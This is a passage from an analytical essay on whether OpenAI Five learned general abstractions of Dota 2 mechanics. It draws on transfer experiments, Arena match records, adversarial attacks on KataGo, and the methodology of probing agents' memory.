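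OpenAI had less success with a stronger agent. After the match against OG, it reported having trained the agent for several weeks with pools of up to 25 heroes. The agent played the new heroes at about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match. OpenAI had not yet investigated why. Its possible explanations included a network that was too small and the difficulty of learning a new hero when every opponent has already mastered theirs. The second would slow down even an agent that understood the rules perfectly.

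The agent that played OG had 17 heroes rather than 18 because OpenAI had removed Lich, whose abilities changed significantly in version 7.20. OpenAI reports no test of how the agent played Lich after the patch, so the removal isn't evidence that it played him badly. But it does mean that the agent's final record doesn't cover one of the larger changes to its heroes. In a blog post the day after the match, Irpan (2019) argued that an agent trained with a small hero pool can't learn about heroes it never meets, so its strategies may not carry over to the full game.

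### Mechanics the agent handled well or badly

Human players are often cautious when their hero is low on health. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five seemed to have a precise sense of when a weakened hero should risk an attack. This is only an impression from watching games, but it is hard to explain by a crude shortcut such as "retreat when health is low", because getting these decisions right requires weighing the hero's health against the damage both sides can do.

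The agent's trouble with Earthshaker's Fissure, a spell that raises a long wall of rock, is some evidence against the hypothesis that it learned abstractions of game mechanics. To use the spell well, a player must judge where the wall will appear and whom it will trap. The agent may have lacked a general grasp of how obstacles block movement. Its controls may also have been too coarse, since it aimed spells by choosing from a 9-by-9 grid of points around the caster or a target.

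The agent left unseen shrapnel zones by reacting to its falling health. This would still have worked after a patch that doubled the size of the zones or halved their damage, and an observer could have taken it for successful adaptation.

Whether an agent learned to handle a mechanic could also depend on when the agent first encountered it. The Divine Rapier is a powerful item that its owner drops on dying and anyone can then pick up. OpenAI Five got the item late in training and had no obvious trouble with it. When OpenAI trained a new agent with the Rapier available from the start, the agent's skill fell as it began to use the item. In a repeat run with the item banned, the agent kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too variable for the new agent to estimate values reliably. OpenAI Five had received the item only after a change in how the heroes shared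 their rewards.

### Starting again from scratch

That new agent was Rerun, which OpenAI trained from scratch for about two months, using about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had trained for ten months, partly on older versions of the game.

OpenAI Five's older knowledge may still have been useful. Rerun benefited from everything the researchers had learned in those ten months, including which training settings worked, while OpenAI Five's training had included their failed experiments. A head start also matters less the longer both agents train, and it gives no lasting advantage if both eventually learn the same mechanics.

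A comparison of speed is more favourable to OpenAI Five. Eight days after moving to version 7.21, the agent beat OG, with a rating of 254. Rerun had a rating of 245 after 33 days and 258 after 42. OpenAI Five sometimes trained at up to three times Rerun's scale, so its eight days were equivalent to at most 24 of Rerun's. Its old parameters clearly helped a great deal on the new version.

However, they could have been just as useful to an agent that had memorised its responses. Most of the game stayed the same, and a stored response remains correct wherever the patch changed nothing, as with the lookup table in the damage example. Eight days was also a lot of training, equal to 2,000 years of Dota 2 at the project's average of 250 years of play a day. A fairer comparison with a beginner would cover only the parts of the game that had changed.

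### Hide-and-seek agents on new tasks

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, made a comparison of this kind in a simpler game. They trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation with movable boxes and ramps, using PPO and self-play, as OpenAI Five did. The game rewarded agents only for hiding or for seeing the hiders. The hiders learned to build forts out of boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in over ramps. The hiders then moved the ramps far away and locked them, and the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the fort, using a quirk of the physics that surprised the researchers. Finally, the hiders learned to lock every box first.

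The researchers then gave the agents five new tasks with the same physics and the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with networks with no earlier training and with agents that had trained in the same world but earned reward for exploring it.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall, then report how many went left and right | Slightly worse than the explorers |
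| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Construction From Blueprint | Put a box on each marked spot | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as the fresh networks, but slower to learn |

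These agents had built shelters in millions of games, but that experience gave them no advantage when they had to build one around something else. They had evidently learned a skill tied to hiding from seekers rather than a general ability to enclose things.

A comparison of agents from different stages of training supports this reading. On the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage, before they had learned to use any tools, did about as well as agents from later stages. So the knowledge of boxes that agents gained by building forts is probably not what helped with Construction From Blueprint. On the memory task Lock and Return, by contrast, agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first, and performance rose at every stage in between.

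Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were entangled and hard to adjust separately. They also think the successful transfers reused the network's representation of objects, while the other tasks would have required it to reuse whole skills. This distinction matters for OpenAI Five because a representation of the current state can remain useful after a rule change even when the behavior built on it no longer works.

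The test may have underestimated what the agents knew. Before each task, the researchers replaced the network's last layer with random weights. Berner and colleagues avoided doing this in surgery because they feared it would destroy learned behaviour. In their surgery paper, Raiman and colleagues list continuing to train without "scrambling transferred weights" as an unsolved problem. If the early updates damaged useful knowledge, slow learning would not show that the agents had lacked it.

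### What a network infers from a few examples

A network that learns quickly isn't necessarily using the right rule, so it also helps to look at how it generalises from a small amount of new training. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. The method was applied to networks trained to predict sequences, not to game-playing agents, but the same reasoning applies to both.

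One of their tests uses a line of five positions. Every sequence of moves starts at position 1, so "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers first trained networks to predict the next move in such sequences. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences. If the network represents position, learning that "right" has the label 1 should lead it to give "right, right, left" the same label. The researchers repeated this with 100 sets of labels, using a fresh copy of the network each time.

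They calculated two scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. The first is high if sequences that end in the same state get the same label. The second is high if sequences that end in different states don't consistently get the same label. Both are necessary, because a network that gave every sequence the label 1 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second. The researchers also fine-tuned networks with no earlier training, and ran the same test on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of discs. These are the results for an LSTM, the type of network in OpenAI Five, and for a transformer, the type in most language models:

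| Network and game | Same state: no earlier training | Same state: trained | Different states: no earlier training | Different states: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, line | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, line | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, Othello | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, Othello | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

On the line task, training clearly taught the LSTM to generalise by position. In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.70 for matching states, but a transformer with no earlier training did just as well, so the effect of training can't be judged without comparing against a fresh network. All the trained networks were good at the original task. In Othello, about 90% of their top predictions were legal moves.

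Vafa and colleagues found that the Othello networks instead tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed exactly the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. It had learned the distinctions that its training task required and represented the rest less clearly, and an agent with a single reward may do the same.

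The researchers also trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems produced a different, nonsensical formula. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model given the planets' true masses and positions. The transformer had learned to predict orbits without learning one underlying rule that it could reuse.

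The method has predictive value, since Othello networks that scored higher were also better at learning other tasks about the board. Its main limitation is that researchers have to propose a structure in advance. A low score is evidence against that structure but doesn't show which one the network uses.

Researchers could test OpenAI Five by changing spell damage, which was not among the agent's inputs. They could halve the damage of every spell, let a copy of the agent practise with only three heroes, then test it with the other 14. An agent with a shared variable for spell damage should stop attempting kills that those 14 heroes' spells can no longer achieve, while one with separate responses for each hero would keep attempting them. Giving an untrained network the same practice would show how much of any improvement came from the inputs and the network's design.

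## What winning and losing against unfamiliar opponents shows

The other half of the evidence for the 2019 hypothesis is that OpenAI Five beat people after training only against copies of itself. A human opponent changes which situations arise in the game but, unlike a patch, doesn't change the rules. Armour, for example, reduces damage by the same amount whoever is attacking. Games against people can therefore show whether an agent relied on habits that its copies shared and people don't, but not whether it can revise what it knows about a mechanic.

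### Randomised training

OpenAI's earliest Dota agents suggest that self-play alone does not make an agent robust. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that its first agent, from March 2017, defeated other bots but "got confused against humans". The developers then randomised the units' health, speed, starting level and other properties during training, and the agent began to beat people. Later, when a tester kept beating the one-on-one bot, OpenAI increased the randomisation, and the tester started to lose.

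OpenAI Five's training included these variations and several more. Berner and colleagues list what changed from game to game:

- Heroes started with slightly different levels, amounts of gold and statistics such as armour.
- The scripts that bought items sometimes swapped, added or left out an item, so the agent met enemies with unusual equipment.
- Each team consisted of five heroes drawn at random from the pool.
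- OpenAI assigned each hero to some of the three lanes, the paths that connect the two bases, and penalised it for leaving them until a random point in the game. Without this rule, the agent had tended to keep all five heroes in one lane. A later comparison found that the rule made little difference.
- Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, had anywhere between zero and its full health.

The agent played a fifth of its games against older versions of itself, and OpenAI also varied which version it met. OpenAI gave each old version a score q and chose it with probability proportional to e^q, so a version that scored 1 lower than another appeared about 37% as often. A version's score dropped whenever the current agent beat it, so the agent mostly met old versions that it still had difficulty beating.

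Berner and colleagues explain that the agent had to encounter a wide variety of situations in training to be robust to human strategies. This is very close to the coverage explanation, but randomisation could also have led the agent to learn rules. Suppose one hero always moves slightly faster than another. An agent could then learn to predict from their names alone that the first will catch the second. Once their speeds vary, the names are not enough, and the agent has to use the speeds. It might learn to compare them, or it might interpolate between the many pairs of speeds it has seen. Either would help against people, whose heroes have speeds within the trained range. To tell the two apart, OpenAI could have varied speed by 10% in training and by 30% in a test, but it reports no such experiment.

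OpenAI varied Roshan's health because its agents avoided the monster even after they became strong enough to kill it. Early agents were too weak and learned to stay away, and later agents kept doing so until OpenAI made Roshan easier to kill. This is some evidence against general rules, since an agent with a general rule for which fights it can win might have noticed that it could now win this one. However, the later agents had no recent experience of fighting Roshan, so their estimates for that fight could easily have been out of date.

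### The record against people

Berner and colleagues list these matches against strong players and OpenAI's own test teams:

| Date | Opponent | Agent's wins–losses | Length of games (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Staff and audience teams | 4–0 | 15–32 |
| 5 August 2018 | Team of game commentators | 2–1 | 22–36 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | 17–49 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans, at The International | 0–2 | 46–52 |
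| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | 32–49 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | 24–28 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | 17–32 |
| April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 21–38 |

All five losses came in August 2018, and all lasted more than 35 minutes. The seven wins up to then took less than 32 minutes each. Berner and colleagues describe an early style that depended on large group fights. It brought quick wins when the agent got ahead, but if the enemy avoided fights early on, the agent fell far behind and could not recover. In self-play, both teams favored these fights, so the agent probably had little practice against opponents who avoided them. One would expect this kind of weakness in an agent that had adapted to playing copies of itself. One of the five losses has another explanation, because the audience had picked a bad line-up for the agent in that game.

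By October, the agent could win long games too. OpenAI attributes its later victories to eight times as much training, and reports that the final version won 99.9% of its games against the August version. The agent improved without training against people. Further self-play may have taught it more general rules, and may also have given it more varied opponents. As the agent improved, it avoided fights when it was behind, so its copies had to learn to play against that strategy.

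### Four days open to the public

An agent that has beaten a few professionals may still have weaknesses that other players can find, so OpenAI let the public play against its agent from 18 to 21 April 2019 in an online event called Arena. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its one-on-one bot. In the post written before Arena opened, Irpan predicted that somebody would find a trick different enough from what the agent had seen in training to beat it.

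The agent played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. That percentage slightly overstates its success, because OpenAI counted as wins 3,140 games that people abandoned, sometimes right after the heroes were chosen. The agent won 99.0% of the other 4,117 games.

Some of the agent's losses were not flukes. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams seemed to have worked out how to beat the agent and had winning streaks of between three and ten games. If every team had a 1% chance in each game, the chance of winning three in a row would be one in a million. These teams were either far stronger than the rest or had found a method they could repeat. OpenAI had turned off the agent's learning, so a method that worked once would have kept working. The method was rare, though, since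 the other 27 winning teams must have won at least 27 games, which leaves at most 15 for these two.

Most teams in Arena had little chance to find and practise such a method, since they played an average of 2.3 games each. After OG's match against the agent, OG player N0tail said his team would start to win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games. Irpan reports seeing exploitable flaws in how the agent handled vision (what each team can see of the map).

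A repeatable way to beat the agent also doesn't show what it lacked. The agent may have misunderstood a game mechanic, or it may have known the mechanics well and chosen a poor strategy.

### Familiar heroes, unfamiliar strategies

The amount of self-play gives a rough idea of how new these games were to the agent. Its 45,000 years of play equal about 526 million 45-minute games, or an average of 107 for each of the 4,900,896 possible match-ups.

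The true number of games for a given match-up could be quite different, because the pool of heroes changed during training, patches altered the heroes, and games varied greatly in length. But even in the last eight days before the match against OG, when the agent trained on the final version of the game, it would have played about 23 million games at the average rate. That is almost five per match-up, and if all line-ups were equally likely, fewer than 1% of match-ups would have been missing.

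The agent had almost certainly played nearly all the combinations of heroes, so its success against people is not evidence that it could handle new ones. People did bring new strategies. A hundred games can't cover everything that ten heroes might do in 45 minutes, especially when the same network controls all ten.

### Playing beside people

Arena also had a cooperative mode in which people joined the agent's team, as they did in a game at the April event. This is the clearest case of zero-shot transfer in the agent's record. The agent had not practiced with human teammates, so new learning can't be confused with old skill here, as it can in the evidence from patches.

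According to WIN.gg, 18,689 people took part in this mode. At the April event, the commentator Sheever said that one of the agent's heroes had died trying to help her, apparently trusting that she knew what she was doing. OpenAI's testers said they felt supported by the agent. These are impressions, and OpenAI gives no win rate for mixed teams that would show how much skill the agent lost. People could also adapt to the agent, which could communicate parts of its plans to them, according to Raiman and colleagues. The human teammates may therefore deserve some of the credit for good teamwork.

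The agent trained alongside copies of itself, but these teammates varied. They carried unusual items, started with different statistics and often stayed in assigned lanes when it might have been better to join a fight. At every step, the agent also received each teammate's position and health, so it could react to what a human teammate had just done without predicting their next move. Cooperative play is good evidence that the agent didn't depend on its teammates making exactly the moves it would have made. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent had learned abstractions of game mechanics, because spells and armour work the same way whoever controls its teammates.

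### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

In Arena, people had to look for weaknesses by hand, but researchers have automated the search in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program.

KataGo is not a pure model-free agent, because its designers gave it the rules of Go and it uses them to search through possible continuations before each move. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and learns through self-play to imitate the results of the search. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo considers per move. Without search, it plays about as well as one of the top 100 European players. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than any human. The results without search are the most comparable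 to OpenAI Five, though KataGo's network still learned from searches that used the true rules.

The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It had to make legal moves, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to see how KataGo would respond.

The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early. In Go, the game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained with, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory. In 247 of 250 games, KataGo passed without removing them and lost. After its final move, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by about 86. A small amount of search defeated this attack, as did a hand-written rule against passing early.

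### The ring attack

With that rule in place, Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker, which found a much deeper weakness. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling all its liberties. The attack uses this rule in four steps:

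1. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up to form a ring.
3. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which usually decides the game.

In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker started its small group on move 20 and began to encircle the ring on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often reflected the danger only one move before the capture.

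The attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 72% when KataGo used 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The researchers also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost, each of which it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five, even with a billion visits.

The attacker ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, and amateurs beat it. Its method was simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then won 14 out of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The same player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

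The most telling evidence comes from pairs of nearly identical positions. Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one or two stones so that the ring was no longer complete. This barely changed the score, and it did not change which groups were safe or which move was best. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A learned abstraction should treat positions alike when the same mechanic governs them, and these versions did not do so for the most basic mechanic in Go.

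### Patching the hole

A player who has learned a general rule for judging groups but overlooked rings should need only a few examples to correct the mistake. KataGo's developer tried something like this in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-picked ring positions and later raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the improved KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and tested two further defences. The first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

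| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-picked positions, to December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Hand-picked positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
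| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The newly trained attacker in the seventh row won only 4% of its games once KataGo had 4,096 visits. But none of the defences stopped every attack, and most of the successful attacks still used a ring, with changes to its size, its position or the shape of the stones inside it. To people, these variants look much the same and are equally easy to defend against, usually by capturing the inner group. The networks learned to handle each variant they trained on but kept losing to new ones. Either memorisation or a set of narrow rules would produce this pattern.

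The gift attack shows that giving an agent a rule as an input may not be enough for it to apply the rule correctly. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The network had trained under this rule and received an input marking the forbidden moves. OpenAI Five's inputs also included many facts about the game, but that doesn't guarantee that the agent used them correctly in unusual situations.

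KataGo's developer suggested that convolutional networks evaluate a group's safety with a local procedure that fails on larger groups. But the transformer lost too, so convolution is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning gives a program little incentive to explore unusual positions. They mention that other researchers tested a hybrid of the two kinds of network in 2024 and found it more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

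### Can an abstraction have holes?

A defender of the 2019 hypothesis can answer that an abstraction can be real but imperfect. KataGo correctly evaluates whether groups are safe in a very wide range of positions, and it could hardly play at a superhuman level otherwise. Its rule may work for nearly every kind of group but fail on rings. People also rely on flawed rules that work most of the time. And because Go is too complex for any program to play perfectly, a determined attacker will find a weakness in any of them.

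This is a good defence of the claim that such programs learn some abstractions, but it gives less support to the claim that an abstraction lets them cope with states they have never seen. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so a rule that fails on them fails where the program has had little practice. A beginner can also understand and avoid the weakness, so the difficulty of Go alone does not explain it.

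An agent's average score can hide a weakness of this kind. Suppose the weakness comes up in one ordinary game in 10,000, and the agent always loses when it does. There would be a 48% chance that it never came up in 7,257 ordinary games. An attacker that can steer play towards the weakness would encounter it in almost every game.

OpenAI Five may or may not have had a comparable weakness. It faced no opponent trained specifically to beat it, and the people in Arena could not query its network. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, including by professionals, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before they did. Four days of Arena are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI Five had no such weakness. Its training was more varied than plain self-play, which may have protected it, but its copies still shared one network's tendencies. OpenAI could use the saved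 parameters to train an attacker against a frozen copy, then check whether the successful attacks exploit an error about a game mechanic, such as where Earthshaker's wall of rock will block a path, or only a strategic mistake.

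## What probes of an agent's memory can and cannot show

Wins and losses are only indirect evidence of an agent's concepts. Researchers can look for the concepts themselves by training probes on the network's activations. Raiman and colleagues built probes of this kind for OpenAI Five, which decode the hidden state that serves as its working memory. These decoders provide much of the internal evidence for the 2019 hypothesis, but a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the agent.

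### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers let the agent play, record its activations at many moments, and label each moment with the fact they are interested in, such as whether a certain tower will fall within a minute. The agent itself doesn't change. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

total = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

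p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

With activations of 2 and 1, weights of 1.5 and −1, and b = −0.5, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. Training adjusts the weights and b to bring these probabilities close to the labels.

The weakest claim a probe can support is that the information is present in the activations. Researchers test this on held-out data because a probe can fit its training data even when the information is absent. OpenAI Five's LSTM has 4,096 units, and a linear probe on that many activations can generally fit any labels for up to 4,097 moments, so a high training score on that many moments or fewer is not evidence for the claim. The held-out moments should come from different games, since two moments a second apart are almost identical.

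The claim that the agent computed the information is stronger than the claim that a probe can decode it from the agent's memory. The control is a baseline probe trained in the same way on the raw observation. If it does as well as the memory probe, the information was already readable in the input. A second baseline is a probe trained on the memory of an untrained network of the same design. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes its inputs and carries traces of old ones forward, so a probe of its memory can beat the raw-observation probe even though the network has learned nothing.

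The probe might also compute the answer itself, especially if it is a neural network. Richens and colleagues note that with supervised probes it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this called a control task. In Dota 2, researchers could toss a coin for each hero, then train a probe to report the result for the nearest enemy. The results don't affect the game, so training would not lead the agent to represent them. If a probe learns them easily, it is powerful enough that its success on the real question is only weak evidence about what the agent represents.

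The strongest claim is that the agent uses the information, and only an intervention can establish it. Researchers alter the activations so that the probe's output changes, then check whether the agent's actions change to match. This is necessary because, as Li and colleagues explain, one half of a layer could contain a perfect model of the world while the rest of the network uses only the other half.

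### A probe at 90% and a baseline at 88%

Suppose a probe of the hidden state predicts whether a tower will fall within a minute, and is right in 900 of 1,000 held-out moments. A baseline probe on the raw observation is right in 880. The tower falls in 300 of these moments, so always answering "no" would be right in 700. Of the hidden-state probe's 90% accuracy, always answering "no" accounts for 70 percentage points, the current observation adds 18, and the hidden state adds 2.

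Those 2 points could be noise. Suppose only the probe was right in 60 moments and only the baseline was right in 40. The difference of 20 is two standard errors (20/√100), which is borderline even if all the moments are independent. If they come from a few games, the evidence is weaker.

But an average can also hide a real difference:

| Moments | Number | Baseline correct | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|
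| Outcome fairly clear from the map | 900 | 828 (92%) | 828 (92%) |
| Outcome unclear from the map | 100 | 52 (52%) | 72 (72%) |
| All | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 900 (90%) |

In this case, the hidden state improves the probe's predictions only in the few moments when the answer can't be predicted from the map alone, but it improves them a great deal. A plan would matter most in those moments, so researchers should report results for them separately.

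Even a gap of 20 points need not mean that the agent inferred something, because the baseline uses only the present observation, while the hidden state may contain a record of the last minute. If a baseline given the last minute of observations also reaches 72%, the agent has only stored what it observed. If the baseline matches the probe everywhere, the probe provides no evidence of a plan, though the agent may still have one.

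### What a spectator could have predicted

Raiman and colleagues report no baseline probe on raw observations for OpenAI Five, and a probe of the agent's memory might not easily outperform a good one. According to Berner and colleagues, each observation includes the direction every visible unit is facing, its recent hit points, and the hero's own previous action. For enemy heroes out of sight, it repeats the values from when the agent last saw them. A probe given only these inputs could detect five heroes facing a tower that is losing health.

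Berner and colleagues make a similar point about the win prediction, writing that even spectators who have played little can estimate who is ahead using simple heuristics. A decoder that forecasts a tower's fall may also be applying simple heuristics to information that the LSTM has merely passed along.

The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how common the events were. If a tower fell soon after 30% of moments, a decoder that always predicted a fall would have a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.46. As an agent improves, its games change and the events might become more or less common, so a rising F1 score could partly reflect that change.

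The closest thing to a control is a comparison between versions of the agent. Decoders predicted the enemy's objectives better from later versions than from early ones, and an untrained LSTM's ability to pass information along can't explain that improvement. But the decoders were trained alongside the agent, so the later versions' decoders had also had more training. To separate the effects of agent and decoder training, researchers would have to freeze several versions of the agent and train a new decoder for each on the same amount of data.

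Two of the decoders have additional problems. Errors in the win prediction weakly influenced the LSTM, so some of the information about who was winning may be in the hidden state because OpenAI trained the network to put it there. The second decoder predicted each hero's final wealth rank, and Berner and colleagues explain that the item-buying scripts used this prediction to decide which heroes should buy items for the whole team. If the decoder predicted that a hero would end up poorest, the script could make that hero spend its gold on shared items, which would help make the prediction true.

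Despite these gaps, the results on held-out games are good evidence that OpenAI Five's memory contained information about coming events. The gaps seriously weaken the claim that it contained plans or game mechanics. The connection to robustness is weaker still, because the scores probably come from Rerun, which trained on only one version of the game.

### Similar vectors without a shared mechanic

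The embeddings need a different kind of baseline. Raiman and colleagues chose their list of similar pairs beforehand, which at least prevented them from searching the trained vectors for pairs that happened to match. But they couldn't use that list to find similarities they hadn't expected. In a fairer test, Dota players would judge the most similar pairs in the whole network, mixed with random pairs, without knowing which were which.

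Even a perfect result on that test might reflect which actions tend to occur together rather than their mechanics. Li and colleagues point out that in text, simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of concepts such as gender, or the relation between countries and their capitals. Actions in a game also occur together in patterns, which can differ from how the actions work. A hero in trouble might use either a healing item or a teleport scroll, though the two work in completely different ways. Two stunning spells work in the same way, but one hero might use its spell to start fights and another to stop enemies from escaping.

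Pairs like these would show whether embeddings reflect mechanics or use. The two stunning spells should be closer together than the healing item and the scroll if the embeddings reflect mechanics, and farther apart if they reflect use. Researchers could also count how often actions occur in similar situations and calculate a baseline similarity from those counts. Only similarity beyond this baseline would suggest that the network had learned something about what the actions do.

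### Reading the state of a capture-the-flag game

Probes have found clearer signs of learned representations in agents that receive less ready-made information. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. The agents received only screen pixels and the points they earned. Thirty of them learned together, and a program generated a new map for every game.

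The researchers took 200 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", and trained linear probes to read each one from an agent's internal state. For the fact that both flags had been dropped away from their bases, the probe had an AUC of 91%, meaning it had a 91% chance of giving a higher score to a random moment when the fact was true than to a random moment when it was false. Guessing would score 50%. For the same fact, a probe on an agent trained by ordinary self-play scored 70%.

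The agents represented facts about the past especially well. They learned about their own base first, then the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and only later their teammate's situation. Some facts ended up in single neurons. For example, one neuron was active exactly when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 games but concentrated in one by about 200,000 games, at which point a probe needs almost no computation of its own to read it.

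This is good evidence that the agents learned to represent the state of the game, since no individual pixel corresponds to a teammate with a flag. It is less clear how much they had to infer, because players could see the status of the flags on their screens. Part of the achievement may have been learning to read a display. The 70% comparison doesn't settle this, because it measures the benefit of the better training method and doesn't isolate what the agent added to the image.

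The agents also trained on extra tasks of predicting rewards and controlling the pixels on the screen, so game reward alone didn't shape their internal representation. The flag neuron's perfect match with the game doesn't show that the agent acted on it. Showing that would take an intervention, such as switching the neuron on when the teammate has no flag and checking whether the agent moves to escort them.

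### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used much stronger controls. They trained agents with an LSTM and a version of PPO to walk to a given point, such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start", in virtual copies of real houses. The agents' only inputs were the goal and their own position and direction, so they could not see or feel anything. They received reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

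The agents reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never visited. Their efficiency score was 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest route and a failed journey counts as zero. A hand-written program that headed for the goal and followed any wall it hit scored 46%, even with perfect advice on whether to turn left or right.

The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe could predict from their memory whether the last move had caused a collision, with 98% accuracy on held-out data. Ten of the 3,072 numbers in memory were enough for 96%. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing. If collisions are rare, however, always answering "no collision" would score much higher than 50%, and the probe's advantage would be smaller. Still, a single observation includes the agent's position but not whether it has just failed to move, so the agent must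 have combined information from at least two steps.

To test for maps, the researchers trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of a journey. The average overlap between the predicted and true plans was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% with the memory of an untrained network that had travelled the same route. The predicted plans often included places the agent had not visited. For example, when the agent had followed one wall, the decoder tended to add a parallel one, as in a corridor. The decoder had probably learned that houses have corridors, so some of the information in the plans came from the decoder rather than the agent's memory.

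### Transplanting a memory

In their most convincing experiment, Wijmans and colleagues gave the final memory of one blind agent to a second one with the same start and goal. The second agent had an efficiency score of 85.0%. It cut out the first agent's detours and took shortcuts through space that the first agent had never crossed. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start, so the memory was not just a list of moves to repeat.

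About 13 points of this efficiency came from the transplanted memory. In the controls, second agents that received an empty memory, or one produced by an untrained network on the same route, scored about 72%. The remaining difference from 62.9% arose partly because the second agents attempted only journeys that the first agent had completed.

The experiment shows that the memory contained map-like information in a form that a similar network could use. It does not quite show that the first agent used the information that way, because the researchers trained the second agent with transplanted memories. In another experiment, they limited how far back the first agent's memory could reach. With only the most recent step, it almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until it could draw on about 1,000 steps. The agent clearly used information from much earlier, though not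 necessarily as a map.

When the researchers trained the same kind of agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes. It completed every journey in that house but none in a new one. Because the network's design was the same, the variety of training determined whether the agent memorised routes or learned a method for exploring. This supports the idea that randomising OpenAI Five's training games could have had a similar effect.

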